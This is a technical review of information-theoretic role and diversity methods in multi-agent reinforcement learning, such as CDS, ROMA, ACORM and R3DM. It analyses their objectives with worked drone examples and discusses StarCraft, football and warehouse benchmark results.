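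CDS also beat QMIX, QPLEX, EOI and MAVEN in three football attacking drills and on four "super hard" StarCraft maps, with five random seeds each. On the corridor map, one unit drew most of the enemies away while the others killed the rest. On two easier maps, CDS did about as well as the baselines, which Li and colleagues attribute to those maps requiring uniform behaviour. They tuned CDS's settings on some of the same maps and drills but left the baselines at their original settings, so the results are better evidence that CDS outperforms the baselines than of how large its lead is.

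In the ablations, CDS depended heavily on the L1 penalty. Without it, CDS fell to about MAVEN's level in a football counterattack and to about QPLEX's level in corridor. Since CDS is built on QPLEX, the identity reward and individual layers added almost nothing in corridor without the penalty. CDS did equally badly there when the identity part of the reward was removed, leaving only the part that favours varied trajectories. Removing the action term reduced performance the least in both tasks. Sharing all layers and supplying the agent's index as an input was worse than plain QPLEX in football but acceptable in corridor.

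### Naming an agent from one observation

Jiang and Lu (2020), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, had already tried a simpler reward. Their method, EOI, trains a classifier to name the agent that made an observation, and agent i receives

r + α p(i|oᵢ),

where p(i|oᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct name. If one drone happens to visit fire A slightly more often, the classifier learns to associate views of A with that drone. The drone then earns more for going there, which makes the classifier more accurate. The reward resembles that of DIAYN, a single-agent method for learning skills, with agents in place of skills.

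This loop needs an initial difference to amplify. Jiang and Lu therefore added two regularisers to the classifier's training. One makes its predictions similar for observations that the same agent made within a few steps of each other, and the other makes each prediction more confident. When all four agents in their version of Pac-Men started with identical weights instead of different ones, EOI did considerably worse without the regularisers but only slightly worse with them.

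In another test, four firefighters shared a tank holding four units of water. QMIX agents put out four nearby fires and ran out of water. With EOI added to an actor-critic method, two agents pumped water from the river and two fought fires in different areas.

EOI cannot help when all agents receive the same observation, because the classifier then has no information to tell them apart. It also does not help when the observation includes the agent's index, because the classifier can identify the agent from that alone.

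### Committing the whole team to a plan

CDS and EOI compare agents with one another, whereas *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) compares episodes. At the start of each episode, a high-level policy draws a latent variable z, and every agent's values depend on that z until the episode ends. The training objective includes the variational lower bound H(z) + E[log q(z|τ_joint)], where q predicts z from the whole team's actions and states.

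MAVEN is designed to improve exploration. Agents that explore by taking occasional random actions rarely complete a long joint plan, whereas a fixed z keeps the whole team on one plan for an episode. In a ten-step matrix game with a best possible return of 13, QMIX's median return over 20 runs settled at 10, while MAVEN's reached 13. On a StarCraft map with two routes to the enemy, the experimenters blocked the short route after 5 million steps. MAVEN switched to the long one, but QMIX did not recover.

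The MAVEN term does not require teammates to behave differently. If one value of z sends both drones to A and another sends both to B, z can be inferred perfectly from the joint trajectory, but the team gets no reward. The method is useful because the high-level policy learns from the task reward alone, so it can favour a value of z that sends the drones to different fires, if there is one. In a shortened corridor task with 16 values of z, performance was worse when z was drawn uniformly than when the policy learned which values to draw, and worse still when the information term was also removed.

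| Method | First variable | Second variable | Limit on their mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDS | An agent's index | The same agent's trajectory | log N |
| EOI | An agent's index | The same agent's current observation | log N |
| MAVEN | A latent variable that the team shares for an episode | The trajectory of the whole team | log of the number of latent values (2.773 nats for 16) |

### When two agents should do the same job

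An agent's index never changes, so rewarding behaviour that reveals the index pushes the same agents apart in every episode. Suppose four agents have three jobs to do, and two of the agents should do the same job. An observer who sees that job done cannot tell which of the two did it, so H(id|τ) is ½ × 0.693 = 0.347 nats and the identity information falls from 1.386 to 1.040 nats. The best division of labour therefore gets a smaller bonus than one in which the two agents differ for no reason.

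The term can also discourage a flexible division of labour. Suppose the two drones start at random, one near each fire, so each should fly to the nearer one. Both follow the same rule, and their trajectories have the same distribution over many episodes, so the identity information is 0 even though the team always covers both fires. Always sending drone 1 to A and drone 2 to B would maximize the identity information, but the flights would be longer whenever each drone starts near the other's fire.

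Li and colleagues respond with the L1 penalty, which penalizes an agent for departing from the shared values. The Pac-Men result supports this, since the agents did share the job of searching for dots. But the penalty only offsets the incentive to differ, and somebody has to set the balance. On one of the two maps where uniform behaviour was best, Li and colleagues reduced β to 0.01, a tenth of its value in corridor. For the same purpose, Jiang and Lu gradually lowered α to zero during training in a large battle and a football task, because individuality was not always compatible with success.

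Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, provide an independent test on tasks without opponents. They ran CDS on top of QPLEX and EOI on top of MAA2C, a standard actor-critic method. Comparing each method with the one beneath it shows how much the result depends on the task. The table gives mean returns over five seeds, and higher is better:

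| Task | MAA2C | EOI | QPLEX | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 2.25 | 6.58 | 0.61 | 4.00 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 6.87 | 12.09 | 11.73 | 27.37 |
| Warehouse, small, 4 robots | 1.38 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 4.11 |
| Covering 5 landmarks, 5 agents | −2,313 | −5,817 | −1,801 | −1,642 |
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, 3 agents | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Pressure plates, 4 agents | −282 | −3,051 | −652 | −1,926 |
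| Moving a ball with pistons | 991 | 948 | 991 | 416 |

CDS improved on QPLEX in tasks where agents must fetch different shelves or cover different landmarks. It did worse in foraging, where agents must eat the same item at the same time, and in the piston task, where they must coordinate closely. EOI was less consistent, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute to its emphasis on individuality. They credit CDS with sharing enough of the agents' useful experience.

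The pattern fits the objection, but the benchmark does not isolate the cause. The methods used the settings from their original papers, and results varied widely between seeds in some warehouse tasks. Several tasks give reward so rarely that failed exploration could also explain a score of zero.

HyperMARL has no diversity reward and lets the agent index affect behavior only when that is useful. In one version, Tessera and colleagues replace the index with a learned vector for each agent. The vectors start at a cosine distance of 1 from each other. After training in a four-agent navigation task, the average distance was 0.88 when all agents had the same goal and 1.01 when each had its own. The task reward alone produced the modest drop to 0.88.

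### Identity in the mixing network, and a bonus that changes sign

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, traced agents' similar behaviour to a different part of the system, the mixing network. They trained QMIX on two StarCraft maps while randomly reordering the agents' values before they entered this network. Performance hardly changed, so the network had not been using the agents' identities. They argue that if the network treats agents as interchangeable, it gives them little reason to specialise.

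Their method, CIA, links an agent's identity to its credit, ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ, which measures how strongly the team's value responds to that agent's value. The credits from all steps of an episode form one vector, and each agent also has a learned identity vector of the same length. A contrastive loss L trains the system to match each identity vector to the right agent's credits among those of all N agents. It gives the bound

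I(credits; identity) ≥ log N − L.

Because L is never negative, the bound also cannot exceed log N.

CIA improved on its baselines on five StarCraft maps with mixed units or large imbalances between the sides. On the sixth, where ten identical marines fight eleven, the benefit was not obvious. This would be expected if the gain comes from specialisation, though the map was also the easiest. The comparison used a version of CDS with a fully shared agent network, without the individual layers that mattered so much in Li and colleagues' football ablation, so it does not show that CIA is better than the full CDS.

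AIR goes further and allows the bonus for being recognisable to become a penalty. A classifier q estimates the probability that a trajectory and action came from agent k, and the agent chooses the action with the highest

Q(τ,a) − α log q(k|τ,a).

When α is negative, the agent favours actions that reveal its index, as in CDS. Zhou and colleagues call this collective exploration. When α is positive, which they call individual exploration, the agent favours actions that make its index harder to identify, either because it rarely takes them or because its teammates often do. They adjust α during training.

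On the corridor map, α was positive for roughly the first 2 million steps, while the agents visited a widening range of situations. It then turned negative, and their trajectories separated. AIR had the best results on five of six StarCraft maps. Versions that could use only one sign of α did substantially worse on both maps where Zhou and colleagues tried them. This is evidence against rewarding distinguishability throughout training. However, the derivation of the rule for adjusting α assumes that α is never negative, so only the experiments support letting it change sign. The comparison also left out CDS and EOI, though it included MAVEN.

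AIR changes when agents should be recognisable, but it still uses each agent's index as the label. *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead holds that a good role representation depends on how an agent behaves, not on which agent it is, so two agents can share a role. Goel and colleagues tie an agent's role to its future trajectory.

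## Tying roles to past and future behaviour

For a role to replace an agent's index, the system has to infer the role from what the agent sees or does. ROMA uses the agent's current observation, ACORM uses its past, and R3DM also tries to use its future. Each choice has its own information term, and the terms are easy to confuse.

### Present, past and future

Three quantities matter here:

- I(role; observation) is how much the agent's current observation reveals about its role.
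- I(role; past | observation) is how much the agent's earlier observations and actions add, for someone who already has the current observation.
- I(role; future | past) is how much the role helps to predict what the agent will do and see next, for someone who already has its whole history, including the current observation.

Suppose a drone is equally likely to have role A or role B and always flies to the matching fire. The table gives the three quantities, in bits, for three ways of getting the role.

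| Where the role comes from | Role and current observation | Role and past, given the observation | Role and future, given the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire the drone can see now | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The fire it saw earlier, before smoke hid the site | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A coin toss in the smoke | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three quantities add up to the information between the role and the whole trajectory, which cannot exceed the role's entropy, here 1 bit.

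The drone follows its role equally faithfully in all three cases, so a zero in the last column does not mean that the role has no effect. When the role comes from something the drone has seen, anyone who knows the drone's history can work out the role, so learning it adds no information. The same is true of any role that a network computes deterministically from an agent's history.

### A role drawn from the current observation

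In ROMA, a small network called the role encoder takes the agent's current observation, o, at every step and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over three numbers. The agent's role, ρ, is a random draw from this distribution. A second network, the role decoder, turns ρ into the weights of the last layer of the agent's value network. The decoder is a hypernetwork like HyperMARL's, but its input is a role instead of an index. All agents share the encoder, the decoder and the earlier layers of the value network, so agents with similar roles value actions similarly. A QMIX mixing network combines their values.

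Nothing in this design stops the role from jumping whenever the view changes, which could make learning unstable. Wang and colleagues wanted roles that an agent's longer-term behaviour would identify, so they set out to maximise I(ρ; h | o), where h is the agent's history before the current observation. They train a network q to predict the role, which gives the variational lower bound

I(ρ; h | o) ≥ E[log q(ρ|h,o) − log p(ρ|o)].

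The negative of the right side is their identifiability loss:

L_I = E[D(p(ρ|o) ‖ q(ρ|h,o))].

### Why the identifiability loss cannot add information

ROMA's encoder draws the role from the current observation alone. For someone who knows o, the earlier history has nothing more to say about ρ, so p(ρ|h,o) = p(ρ|o). Therefore

I(ρ; h | o) = E[log p(ρ|h,o)/p(ρ|o)] = E[log 1] = 0,

whatever the networks' weights. This is the drone that takes its role from the fire it can see now. Training can bring the lower bound up to 0 but cannot raise the information itself.

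The paper's appendix confirms the premise. It starts from a general role distribution, then states that ROMA's roles are independent of local histories given the observations. This allows p(ρ|h,o) to be replaced with p(ρ|o), which turns the bound into the KL loss above. The same independence makes the information on the left side zero, but the paper does not include this result.

Minimising L_I still has an effect, which depends on what q receives. If q had the full current observation, it could copy the encoder and bring the loss to 0 without changing any roles. In the implementation, q's input is the memory of the agent's value network after the previous step, so q has to predict the role before the new observation arrives. The best possible q then predicts the average role distribution for each history, and the loss that remains is

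I(ρ; o | h),

the information that the new observation adds about the role. Training the encoder to lower the loss reduces this quantity. L_I is therefore a penalty on roles that the agent's history did not make predictable.

In a single role dimension, the divergence between two Gaussians with a variance of 0.1, the smallest ROMA allows, is the squared difference of their means divided by 0.2. If q predicts a mean of +1 and a sudden change of view moves the actual mean to −1, the penalty is 20 nats. If the mean drifts by 0.1, the penalty is only 0.05 nats. The term therefore penalises jumps much more than gradual changes, which gives the stability that Wang and colleagues wanted. But the loss would also be 0 if every agent had the same role distribution all the time, so the term cannot create a division of labour by itself.

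The flaw comes from combining the encoder with the objective, and a different kind of role can avoid it. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar conditional objective, but defines an agent's role as the shares of other agents' rewards that it receives. The agent's own observation need not determine those shares, so its past can carry extra information about them.

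### Similar roles or different behaviour

ROMA's other loss is meant to produce specialists. For any two agents, it asks that they either have similar roles or behave quite differently. Since nobody knows in advance which agents belong together, ROMA trains another network to output a dissimilarity dᵢⱼ between the trajectories of agents i and j. These values form a matrix D. The aim is to have as few non-zero entries in D as possible, subject to

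I(ρᵢ; τⱼ | oⱼ) + dᵢⱼ > U for every pair i ≠ j.

This cross-agent information can be positive, unlike the information between an agent's role and its own past. Agent i's role depends on agent i's observation, which agent j's history may help to predict.

Gradient learning cannot minimise a count of non-zero entries directly, so ROMA uses the overall size of the matrix, ‖D‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The role predictor q stands in for the information:

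L_D = ‖D‖ − Σ min{q(ρᵢ|τⱼ,oⱼ) + dᵢⱼ, U}.

The sum runs over all ordered pairs. ROMA rescales the information and dissimilarity values to lie between 0 and 1 and sets U to 1.

With two drones, if each one's trajectory fits the other's role, q is 1, d can be 0 and the loss is −2. If neither trajectory fits the other's role, q is 0, and the loss is lowest when d is 1, at √2 − 2 ≈ −0.59. So the loss allows the drones to have different roles, but it is lower when their roles match. Any pressure to specialise has to come from the task reward or from the rescaling, which stretches small differences between pairs to fill the range from 0 to 1.

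Wang and colleagues removed one or both of ROMA's losses on three StarCraft maps, using five random seeds, and found that L_D contributed more than L_I. With neither loss, ROMA did worse than QMIX on two of the three maps and never won on MMM2. Adding L_I alone made training steadier, for example on a map with ten identical marines, but raised performance only slightly. This fits the reading of L_I as a penalty on sudden role changes. A QMIX enlarged to about the same number of parameters did not match ROMA, so ROMA's gain did not come from size alone.

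On MMM2, one Medivac (a healer), two Marauders and seven Marines face a stronger army. After training, the learned dissimilarity averaged 0.96 between agents of different unit types and 0.08 between agents of the same type. The network therefore separates unit types, but the rescaling pushes values towards the ends of the range, and different units would produce different trajectories even without roles.

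The way roles changed during training is more informative. The Medivac's role had separated from the others by 6 million steps, around the time the team started to win. The roles of Marauders and Marines then moved apart as the win rate rose further, up to 10 million steps. On the map with identical marines, roles grouped by position at the start of a battle and by remaining health later, when the healthiest marines moved forward to draw fire. An agent's index alone could not have produced the grouping by health, because any marine might turn out to be the healthiest. But these are pictures of selected battles, and the order of events does not show that the roles caused the wins.

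### Clustering agents by what they have done

ACORM, the method in *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, computes roles from an agent's whole history because a single observation may not capture complex behaviour. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, compresses the history into an embedding e of 128 numbers. A role encoder then turns e into a role vector z of 64 numbers, and the agent's policy depends on z.

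To train the encoder, ACORM periodically sorts the agents into K clusters by their embeddings. It uses K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points around K centres. Two agents in the same cluster form a positive pair, and two agents in different clusters form a negative pair. The contrastive loss for agent i is

L = −log [S₊ / (S₊ + S₋)].

S₊ is the sum of exp(zᵢᵀWzⱼ), where W is a learned matrix, over agents j in agent i's cluster, and S₋ is the same sum over all other agents. Lowering the loss draws role vectors in the same cluster together and pushes those in different clusters apart.

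If M is the role that a cluster stands for, the loss is supposed to give the bound

I(z; M) ≥ log K − L.

This bound, like CIA's, has a maximum. It is log K, or 1.099 nats for the usual K of 3. Suppose an agent has one positive pair, with a score of 2, and one negative pair from each of the other two clusters, both with a score of 0. Then L = −log[e²/(e² + 2)] = 0.240, where e is the base of natural logarithms, and the bound is 0.859 nats. If all three scores are equal, L is log 3 and the bound is 0.

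This reading holds only if the roles are equally likely and there is one example of each, but real clusters differ in size. Suppose K-means splits ten agents into clusters of seven, two and one, even though all their role vectors are identical. If each agent counts as a member of its own cluster, as in Goel and colleagues' version of the loss, the average loss is 0.802. The formula then gives 0.297 nats of information, when the true value is 0. With unequal clusters, the correct upper limit is the entropy of the cluster labels, which is below log K.

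A larger limitation is that the role vector and the cluster label both come from the same embedding, so I(z; M) measures how well the role vectors preserve the clusters, not whether agents with different role vectors later act differently. K-means also returns K clusters whether or not the task has K jobs.

A battle on MMM2 shows both the benefit and the limitation of roles that follow the situation. At first, ACORM put the Marauders and most of the Marines in separate clusters. By step 12, both Marauders had joined five Marines in an attacking group, while two badly injured Marines had split off. This regrouping lets different unit types share what they learn about attacking. By step 40, however, the two Marauders and one Marine were in a cluster of dead units, which have no role to play in the battle.

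ACORM outperformed QMIX and six other methods, including EOI, CDS and CIA, on all the super-hard StarCraft maps and most of the other maps, over five seeds. It also uses its roles in the mixing network, where an attention mechanism weights each agent's role vector by its relevance to the current state. Removing either the contrastive loss or the attention mechanism reduced performance on three super-hard maps, but both reduced versions still beat QMIX, so the contrastive loss alone does not explain the improvement over QMIX.

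### Why the two drones can get the same role

If the two drones have the same view and have not yet moved, their histories are identical, so a shared network that computes roles from history gives both the same role vector. K-means then puts both vectors in the same cluster. If the views differ slightly, the role vectors may differ too, but the contrastive loss does not make that difference affect which fire each drone chooses.

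ROMA's random draws can give the drones different roles, but the draws are independent. With two equally likely roles, the drones would still get the same role half the time, as they do when each tosses a coin.

Goel and colleagues respond by asking that the role also shape what an agent does next. Their method, R3DM, builds on ACORM and starts from I(future; role | past). The proposed lower bound has two parts:

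I(future; m | τ) ≥ I(z; e) + I(future; z | τ),

where m is the role, z is its learned vector, τ is the history and e is the embedding of that history. The first part asks for roles that reflect the past, and the second asks for roles that shape the future.

The inequality does not hold in general. Suppose there are two equally likely roles, the history fully determines the role, and the role vector takes a different value for each. The left side is then 0 because the history already determines the role. On the right, I(future; z | τ) is 0 for the same reason, but I(z; e) is 0.693 nats. The proof avoids this contradiction only by assuming that p(e|τ) is approximately p(e), meaning that the history gives almost no information about the embedding. But a network computes the embedding from that history. It is better to treat the two parts as separate training goals, which the experiments can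 test, than as a bound on one quantity.

R3DM keeps ACORM's contrastive loss to tie roles to past behaviour, and adds an intrinsic reward to tie them to future behaviour. This reward is split into actions and observations, as in CDS, but uses roles in place of identities.

### R3DM's rewards for the next step

The policy reward for agent i at each step is

r_pol = D(softmax Q(·|τᵢ,zᵢ) ‖ (1/N) Σⱼ softmax Q(·|τᵢ,zⱼ)).

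Agent i's history is fed to the value network with each team member's role in turn, and the resulting action probabilities are averaged. The reward measures how far the agent's actual probabilities are from that average.

If role A gives a drone a 0.9 probability of flying to fire A and role B gives it 0.1, two drones with different roles each receive a reward of 0.368 nats, as in the CDS example. If both have role A, their average probability of flying to fire A is also 0.9, so the reward is 0.

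R3DM's algorithm computes the role z deterministically from the history τ, so the strict conditional information I(future; z | τ) is 0. Swapping roles in this way avoids that zero, because the reward treats the role as if it were drawn at random from those present in the team. The reward can therefore be positive whenever the policy depends on the role.

The diversity reward cannot separate two drones with identical histories, because they have the same role vector and the reward is zero. During training, a random exploratory action can give the drones different histories and so different roles, and the reward can amplify the difference. But if they start with identical views after training, when they no longer take random actions, they will again have the same role. Agents in StarCraft usually start in different places, so the experiments there do not test this case.

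The dynamics reward is the counterpart of CDS's observation term, with the role vector in place of the index:

r_dyn = β₁ log q(o′|τ,a,z) − log p(o′|τ,a).

Both predictors, q and p, are world models from the Dreamer family, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will change. R3DM can also include a term for the models' hidden states, but Goel and colleagues set its weight to 0 in every experiment.

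With perfect predictors, the role would add nothing to this reward either, since both predictors already have the history from which R3DM computes the role. The reward would reduce to (1−β₁)H(o′|τ,a), which, as in CDS, rewards unpredictable observations when β₁ is below 1 and penalises them when it is above 1. When β₁ is 1, this term is zero, so any reward comes from prediction errors. The published value is below 1 in five of the six SMACv2 settings, 1 on three of the original StarCraft maps and 2 on two others. The dynamics reward may therefore encourage exploration in one setting and discourage it in another.

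Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the predictors leave out the influence of teammates' actions and roles. That influence is what matters in the drone problem, where the value of flying to fire A depends on where the other drone goes.

### What R3DM achieved

Goel and colleagues compared R3DM with QMIX, ACORM, CIA, CDS and two other methods over five seeds. On six hard and super-hard SMAC maps, R3DM improved most clearly on the three super-hard maps corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. They report that it raised win rates by up to 20% across the two benchmarks.

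The results on SMACv2, where unit types and starting positions vary, were more modest. With five units on each side, R3DM and ACORM had similar win rates in two of the three settings, and R3DM did better in the third. When ten agents faced eleven enemies, no method made much progress, although R3DM was slightly ahead in two of the three settings. CDS earned lower returns in all six settings. An agent's index doesn't indicate its unit type in SMACv2, so CDS's poor results fit the argument for replacing identities with roles.

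Some of R3DM's gain over ACORM may come from tuning, because R3DM's reward weights vary from map to map and ACORM has no such weights to adjust.

One battle on 3s5z_vs_3s6z shows the kind of behaviour Goel and colleagues wanted. ACORM and R3DM both had clearly separated role clusters at the first step. By step 20, ACORM's agents were all attacking together despite their different roles. In the R3DM team, one ranged unit drew three enemies away while the others split into two groups and beat the weakened army. This is a hand-picked example, but it illustrates that well-separated role vectors can fail to produce a division of labour.

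The ablations, on the same map, give a better idea of what mattered:

| Change to R3DM | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the intrinsic rewards, which leaves ACORM | Worst of the three versions |
| Remove contrastive learning but keep the rewards | Better than ACORM, worse than full R3DM |
| Predict two steps ahead instead of one | No significant improvement |
| Predict five or ten steps ahead | Worse, and worst at ten |
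| Vary the number of role clusters from 2 to 8 | No significant difference in final performance; fastest learning with 3 |

R3DM's rewards helped even without contrastive learning, which supports rewarding agents when their roles affect behaviour. But no ablation tests the policy reward and the dynamics reward separately, so the future observations in the objective may contribute little.

The results on prediction length also narrow the claim about future behaviour. R3DM normally predicts one step ahead, so the future part of its reward covers only the next action and observation. Goel and colleagues suspect that prediction errors build up over longer horizons. With a one-step horizon, the reward gives no direct help to a role that becomes useful only after a long manoeuvre.

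### More roles did not mean better teams

Going from two clusters to eight raises the contrastive ceiling from 0.693 to 2.079 nats, but R3DM's final performance did not change significantly. ACORM also performed similarly with two to five clusters on most maps. The exception was 5m_vs_6m, where performance fell slightly with five clusters. The team on that map has five agents, so each agent had its own cluster and the contrastive loss pushed all their roles apart, much as a reward for revealing an agent's index would.

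Role vectors can also form subgroups within a K-means cluster. In one ACORM battle with K = 3, seven Marines shared a cluster, but their role vectors separated the healthier Marines from the weaker ones. This may explain why the exact number of clusters mattered so little. Both methods require the designer to choose that number in advance, which Goel and colleagues list as a limitation. They used three clusters in most settings, four in one SMACv2 setting and five on 5m_vs_6m.

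### Clustering actions instead of agents

A role that limits which actions an agent may take affects behaviour without any information reward. *RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) builds roles this way. It trains a network to represent each action by its effects, by predicting the agent's next observation and the team's reward from that action, the agent's current observation and its teammates' actions. After 50,000 steps, K-means groups actions with similar effects, and each group becomes the set of actions available to one role. These sets stay fixed for the rest of training, which usually lasts 2 million steps.

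A role selector then gives each agent a role for several steps at a time, and the agent can choose only from that role's actions during those steps. On the corridor map, the network grouped actions into attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, it also separated attacks on the two types of enemy.

Compared with ROMA, QMIX and three other methods over eight seeds, RODE had the best results on 10 of the 14 SMAC maps, including all nine hard and super-hard ones. It usually needed more training on the five easy maps. In ablations on the three hardest maps, RODE did no better than QMIX when its roles were random subsets of actions. It performed about as well as QMIX when every role had all the actions and the networks did not use the learned action representations. Performance fell only slightly when RODE kept its effect-based action groups but the policies did not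 use those representations. Roles therefore helped because they restricted agents to useful groups of actions, and guaranteeing that each role changes behaviour was not enough.

Because the groups describe actions rather than particular agents, a trained policy can also be used with a larger team. RODE's corridor policy, trained with six agents, still won half its battles with 18 agents without further training.

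Goel and colleagues, however, argue that fixed action groups prevent effective coordination because a role's available actions cannot change as the team learns. Two roles may also use the same actions at different times or in different places. For example, two football players may both move and pass but cover different parts of the pitch.

RODE also leaves the drone problem unsolved. All agents share a role selector, which uses each agent's own history to pick the role with the highest value, so two drones with the same history choose the same role. Wang, Gupta and colleagues recognise that agents choosing at the same time may all pick the same type of target, so they train the selector with a QMIX mixing network. But QMIX cannot represent the drones' payoffs, whether the drones choose actions or roles.

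### Assigning roles to the team together

*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes this source of duplication by assigning roles jointly in teams of three language-model agents that search documents to answer questions. An encoder receives 30 statistics about an agent's behaviour so far, such as how often it searches, and is trained to predict the agent's next action, whether the agent will find useful evidence later, and the team's final reward. K-means then groups the encoder's output vectors into roles, and a fixed rule gives each agent a different one. If there are too few roles, the remaining agents get a generic collaborative role.

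Role discovery thus involves predicting the future, and the roles stay fixed during later episodes. Two agents cannot take the same specialist role just because their histories match. But unlike ROMA's marines, an agent cannot change roles when the situation changes.

To separate the effect of a role from that of the agent holding it, Liu, Han and colleagues reassigned roles among agents and changed the speaking order without further training. Adding the role to a predictor that already had the agent's identity and the stage of the conversation reduced the error (log loss) in predicting the agent's next action by about 19%, so the role added information that identity and stage did not provide. The agent with the "Researcher" role searched on 97% of its turns, and the "Verifier" on 61%.

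On MuSiQue, a test that requires combining evidence from several documents, the team with learned roles answered 31.5% of questions exactly. A three-agent team without roles answered 20.0%, and one with mismatched learned roles answered 8.5%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar test, the figures were 49.0%, 38.0% and 42.3%. Because mismatched roles did better than no roles on this second test, some of the gain there did not depend on giving each agent the right role. Differences in training may also explain part of the gap, because the teams shared the same underlying model and evaluation but may not have shared the same training objective.

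## Spreading roles by the maximum entropy principle

An information term ties roles to behaviour, but a designer also has to decide how often each role should occur. One answer is the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. It selects the highest-entropy distribution that fits what is known. Any other choice would assume something the known facts do not support. CORD, the role method from Matsuyama and colleagues, starts from this principle.

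### Discrete roles

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, write the principle as an optimisation problem: choose the distribution p that maximises H(p), subject to linear constraints on p. If the only constraint is that the probabilities of K roles add up to 1, the answer is to give each role a probability of 1/K. The KL divergence from any p to this uniform distribution u is

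D(p‖u) = log K − H(p),

and since a divergence is never negative, H(p) cannot exceed log K.

Further constraints change the maximum entropy distribution. Suppose a controller draws a pair of roles for the two drones, and each drone flies to the fire that matches its role. The table gives the maximum entropy distribution over the four possible pairs under each of three constraints on the expected reward.

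| Required reward | Probability of (A,B) and of (B,A) | Probability of (A,A) and of (B,B) | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 each | 0.05 each | 1.469 |
| 1 | 0.5 each | 0 | 1 |

With no requirement, the result is the same as two independent coin tosses, and the drones earn 0.5 on average. They do better only when the designer adds knowledge about the task, which lowers the entropy.

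The roles in the lower two rows are correlated, so the controller has to draw them jointly. Waugh and colleagues allow for such correlation in their model of games. They compare the source of the joint draw to a traffic light, which gives each driver a separate signal.

One method for predicting how players will behave requires that the predicted behaviour leave them with no more regret than the observed behaviour did, for every set of preferences in the model. Among the distributions that meet this requirement, the one with the highest entropy has the smallest worst-case log loss, which is a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens. In the simplest case, a forecaster who gives two roles a probability of ½ each has a log loss of 0.693 nats whichever role occurs, while one who gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 2.303 nats if the second role occurs.

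This guarantee is about prediction, but a designer of roles chooses a distribution to increase the team's reward. The guarantee therefore doesn't justify uniform roles. The best argument for them is that every role gets equal practice.

### Continuous roles need a limit on their spread

ROMA and CORD use roles made of continuous numbers. For these, the usual measure is differential entropy:

h(c) = −∫ p(c) log p(c) dc.

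A role spread evenly between 0 and a has an entropy of log a, which is negative when a is below 1. The entropy grows without limit as a grows, so no distribution has maximum entropy unless something restricts the spread.

If the mean and the variance σ² are fixed, the distribution with the highest entropy is a Gaussian, with

h = ½ log(2πeσ²).

For N roles with a fixed covariance matrix Σ, the maximum is again a Gaussian, and its entropy is

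h = (N/2) log(2πe) + ½ log|Σ|,

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The proof in StatProofBook's *Multivariate normal distribution maximizes differential entropy for fixed covariance* compares this Gaussian, g, with any other density f that has the same covariance. We can give f the same mean too, since shifting a distribution does not change its entropy. The logarithm of g is a quadratic function, so its average is the same under f as under g, namely −h(g). Therefore D(f‖g) = h(g) − h(f), and since this is never negative, h(f) cannot exceed h(g).

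The limit on variance matters because a network could otherwise raise role entropy without changing any behaviour. Suppose a drone flies to A when its role is positive and to B when its role is negative. Increasing the role's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises its entropy from 1.419 to 3.722 nats, but the drone still visits each fire half the time, so the mutual information between role and destination stays at 1 bit.

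Fixing the variance prevents this, but the entropy still favours independent roles. If two drones' roles have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, then |Σ| = 1 − ρ², and the drones go to different fires with probability ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation between the roles | Joint entropy in nats | Probability of going to different fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.008 | 0.144 |
| 0 | 2.838 | 0.500 |
| −0.9 | 2.008 | 0.856 |

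The entropy is the same for the correlation that helps the team and the one that harms it.

### Role entropy and action entropy

Role entropy differs from the entropy in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for choosing its actions at random. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm of this kind, adds α times the entropy of the agent's actions to the task reward, so the agent keeps trying alternatives.

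Consider two drones and two fires. The first drone picks its role with a fair coin and always flies to the fire that matches, so it has 1 bit of role entropy and no action entropy once its role is known. The second has a fixed role and picks its fire with a fair coin, which gives it no role entropy and 1 bit of action entropy. Both drones visit each fire equally often, but knowing the role helps predict the destination only for the first drone.

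Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, use both kinds of entropy in DIAYN, which trains a single agent to learn many skills without any task reward. At the start of each episode, DIAYN draws a skill z from a distribution p(z), and the agent follows it until the episode ends. The objective is

F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S),

where S is a state and A an action. The first term rewards skills that lead to different states. The second rewards varied actions across all the skills together. The third penalises skills that differ in their actions alone, because an observer cannot tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup does not move.

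Writing out the information terms gives

F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

Here H(A|S,Z) is the randomness of actions within a skill. DIAYN treats each of the three terms separately:

- It fixes p(z) as uniform, which makes H(Z) as large as possible.
- It lowers H(Z|S) by training a network q to guess the skill from the state and rewarding the agent with log q(z|s) − log p(z).
- It raises H(A|S,Z) with soft actor-critic, using α = 0.1.

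With 50 skills, the reward for being recognisable is at most log 50 = 3.912 nats per step. The term −log p(z) is constant, but it keeps the reward positive whenever q assigns the correct skill a probability above 1/50. Without it, the reward would be negative and the agent would learn to end episodes early.

Too much action entropy makes skills harder to recognise, because random actions can take the agent into states that another skill uses. Eysenbach and colleagues tested several values of α on a point moving in a box. With a small α, the skills moved the point far in different directions but left large areas unexplored. With a larger α, they covered more of the box, but raising α further made them difficult to tell apart.

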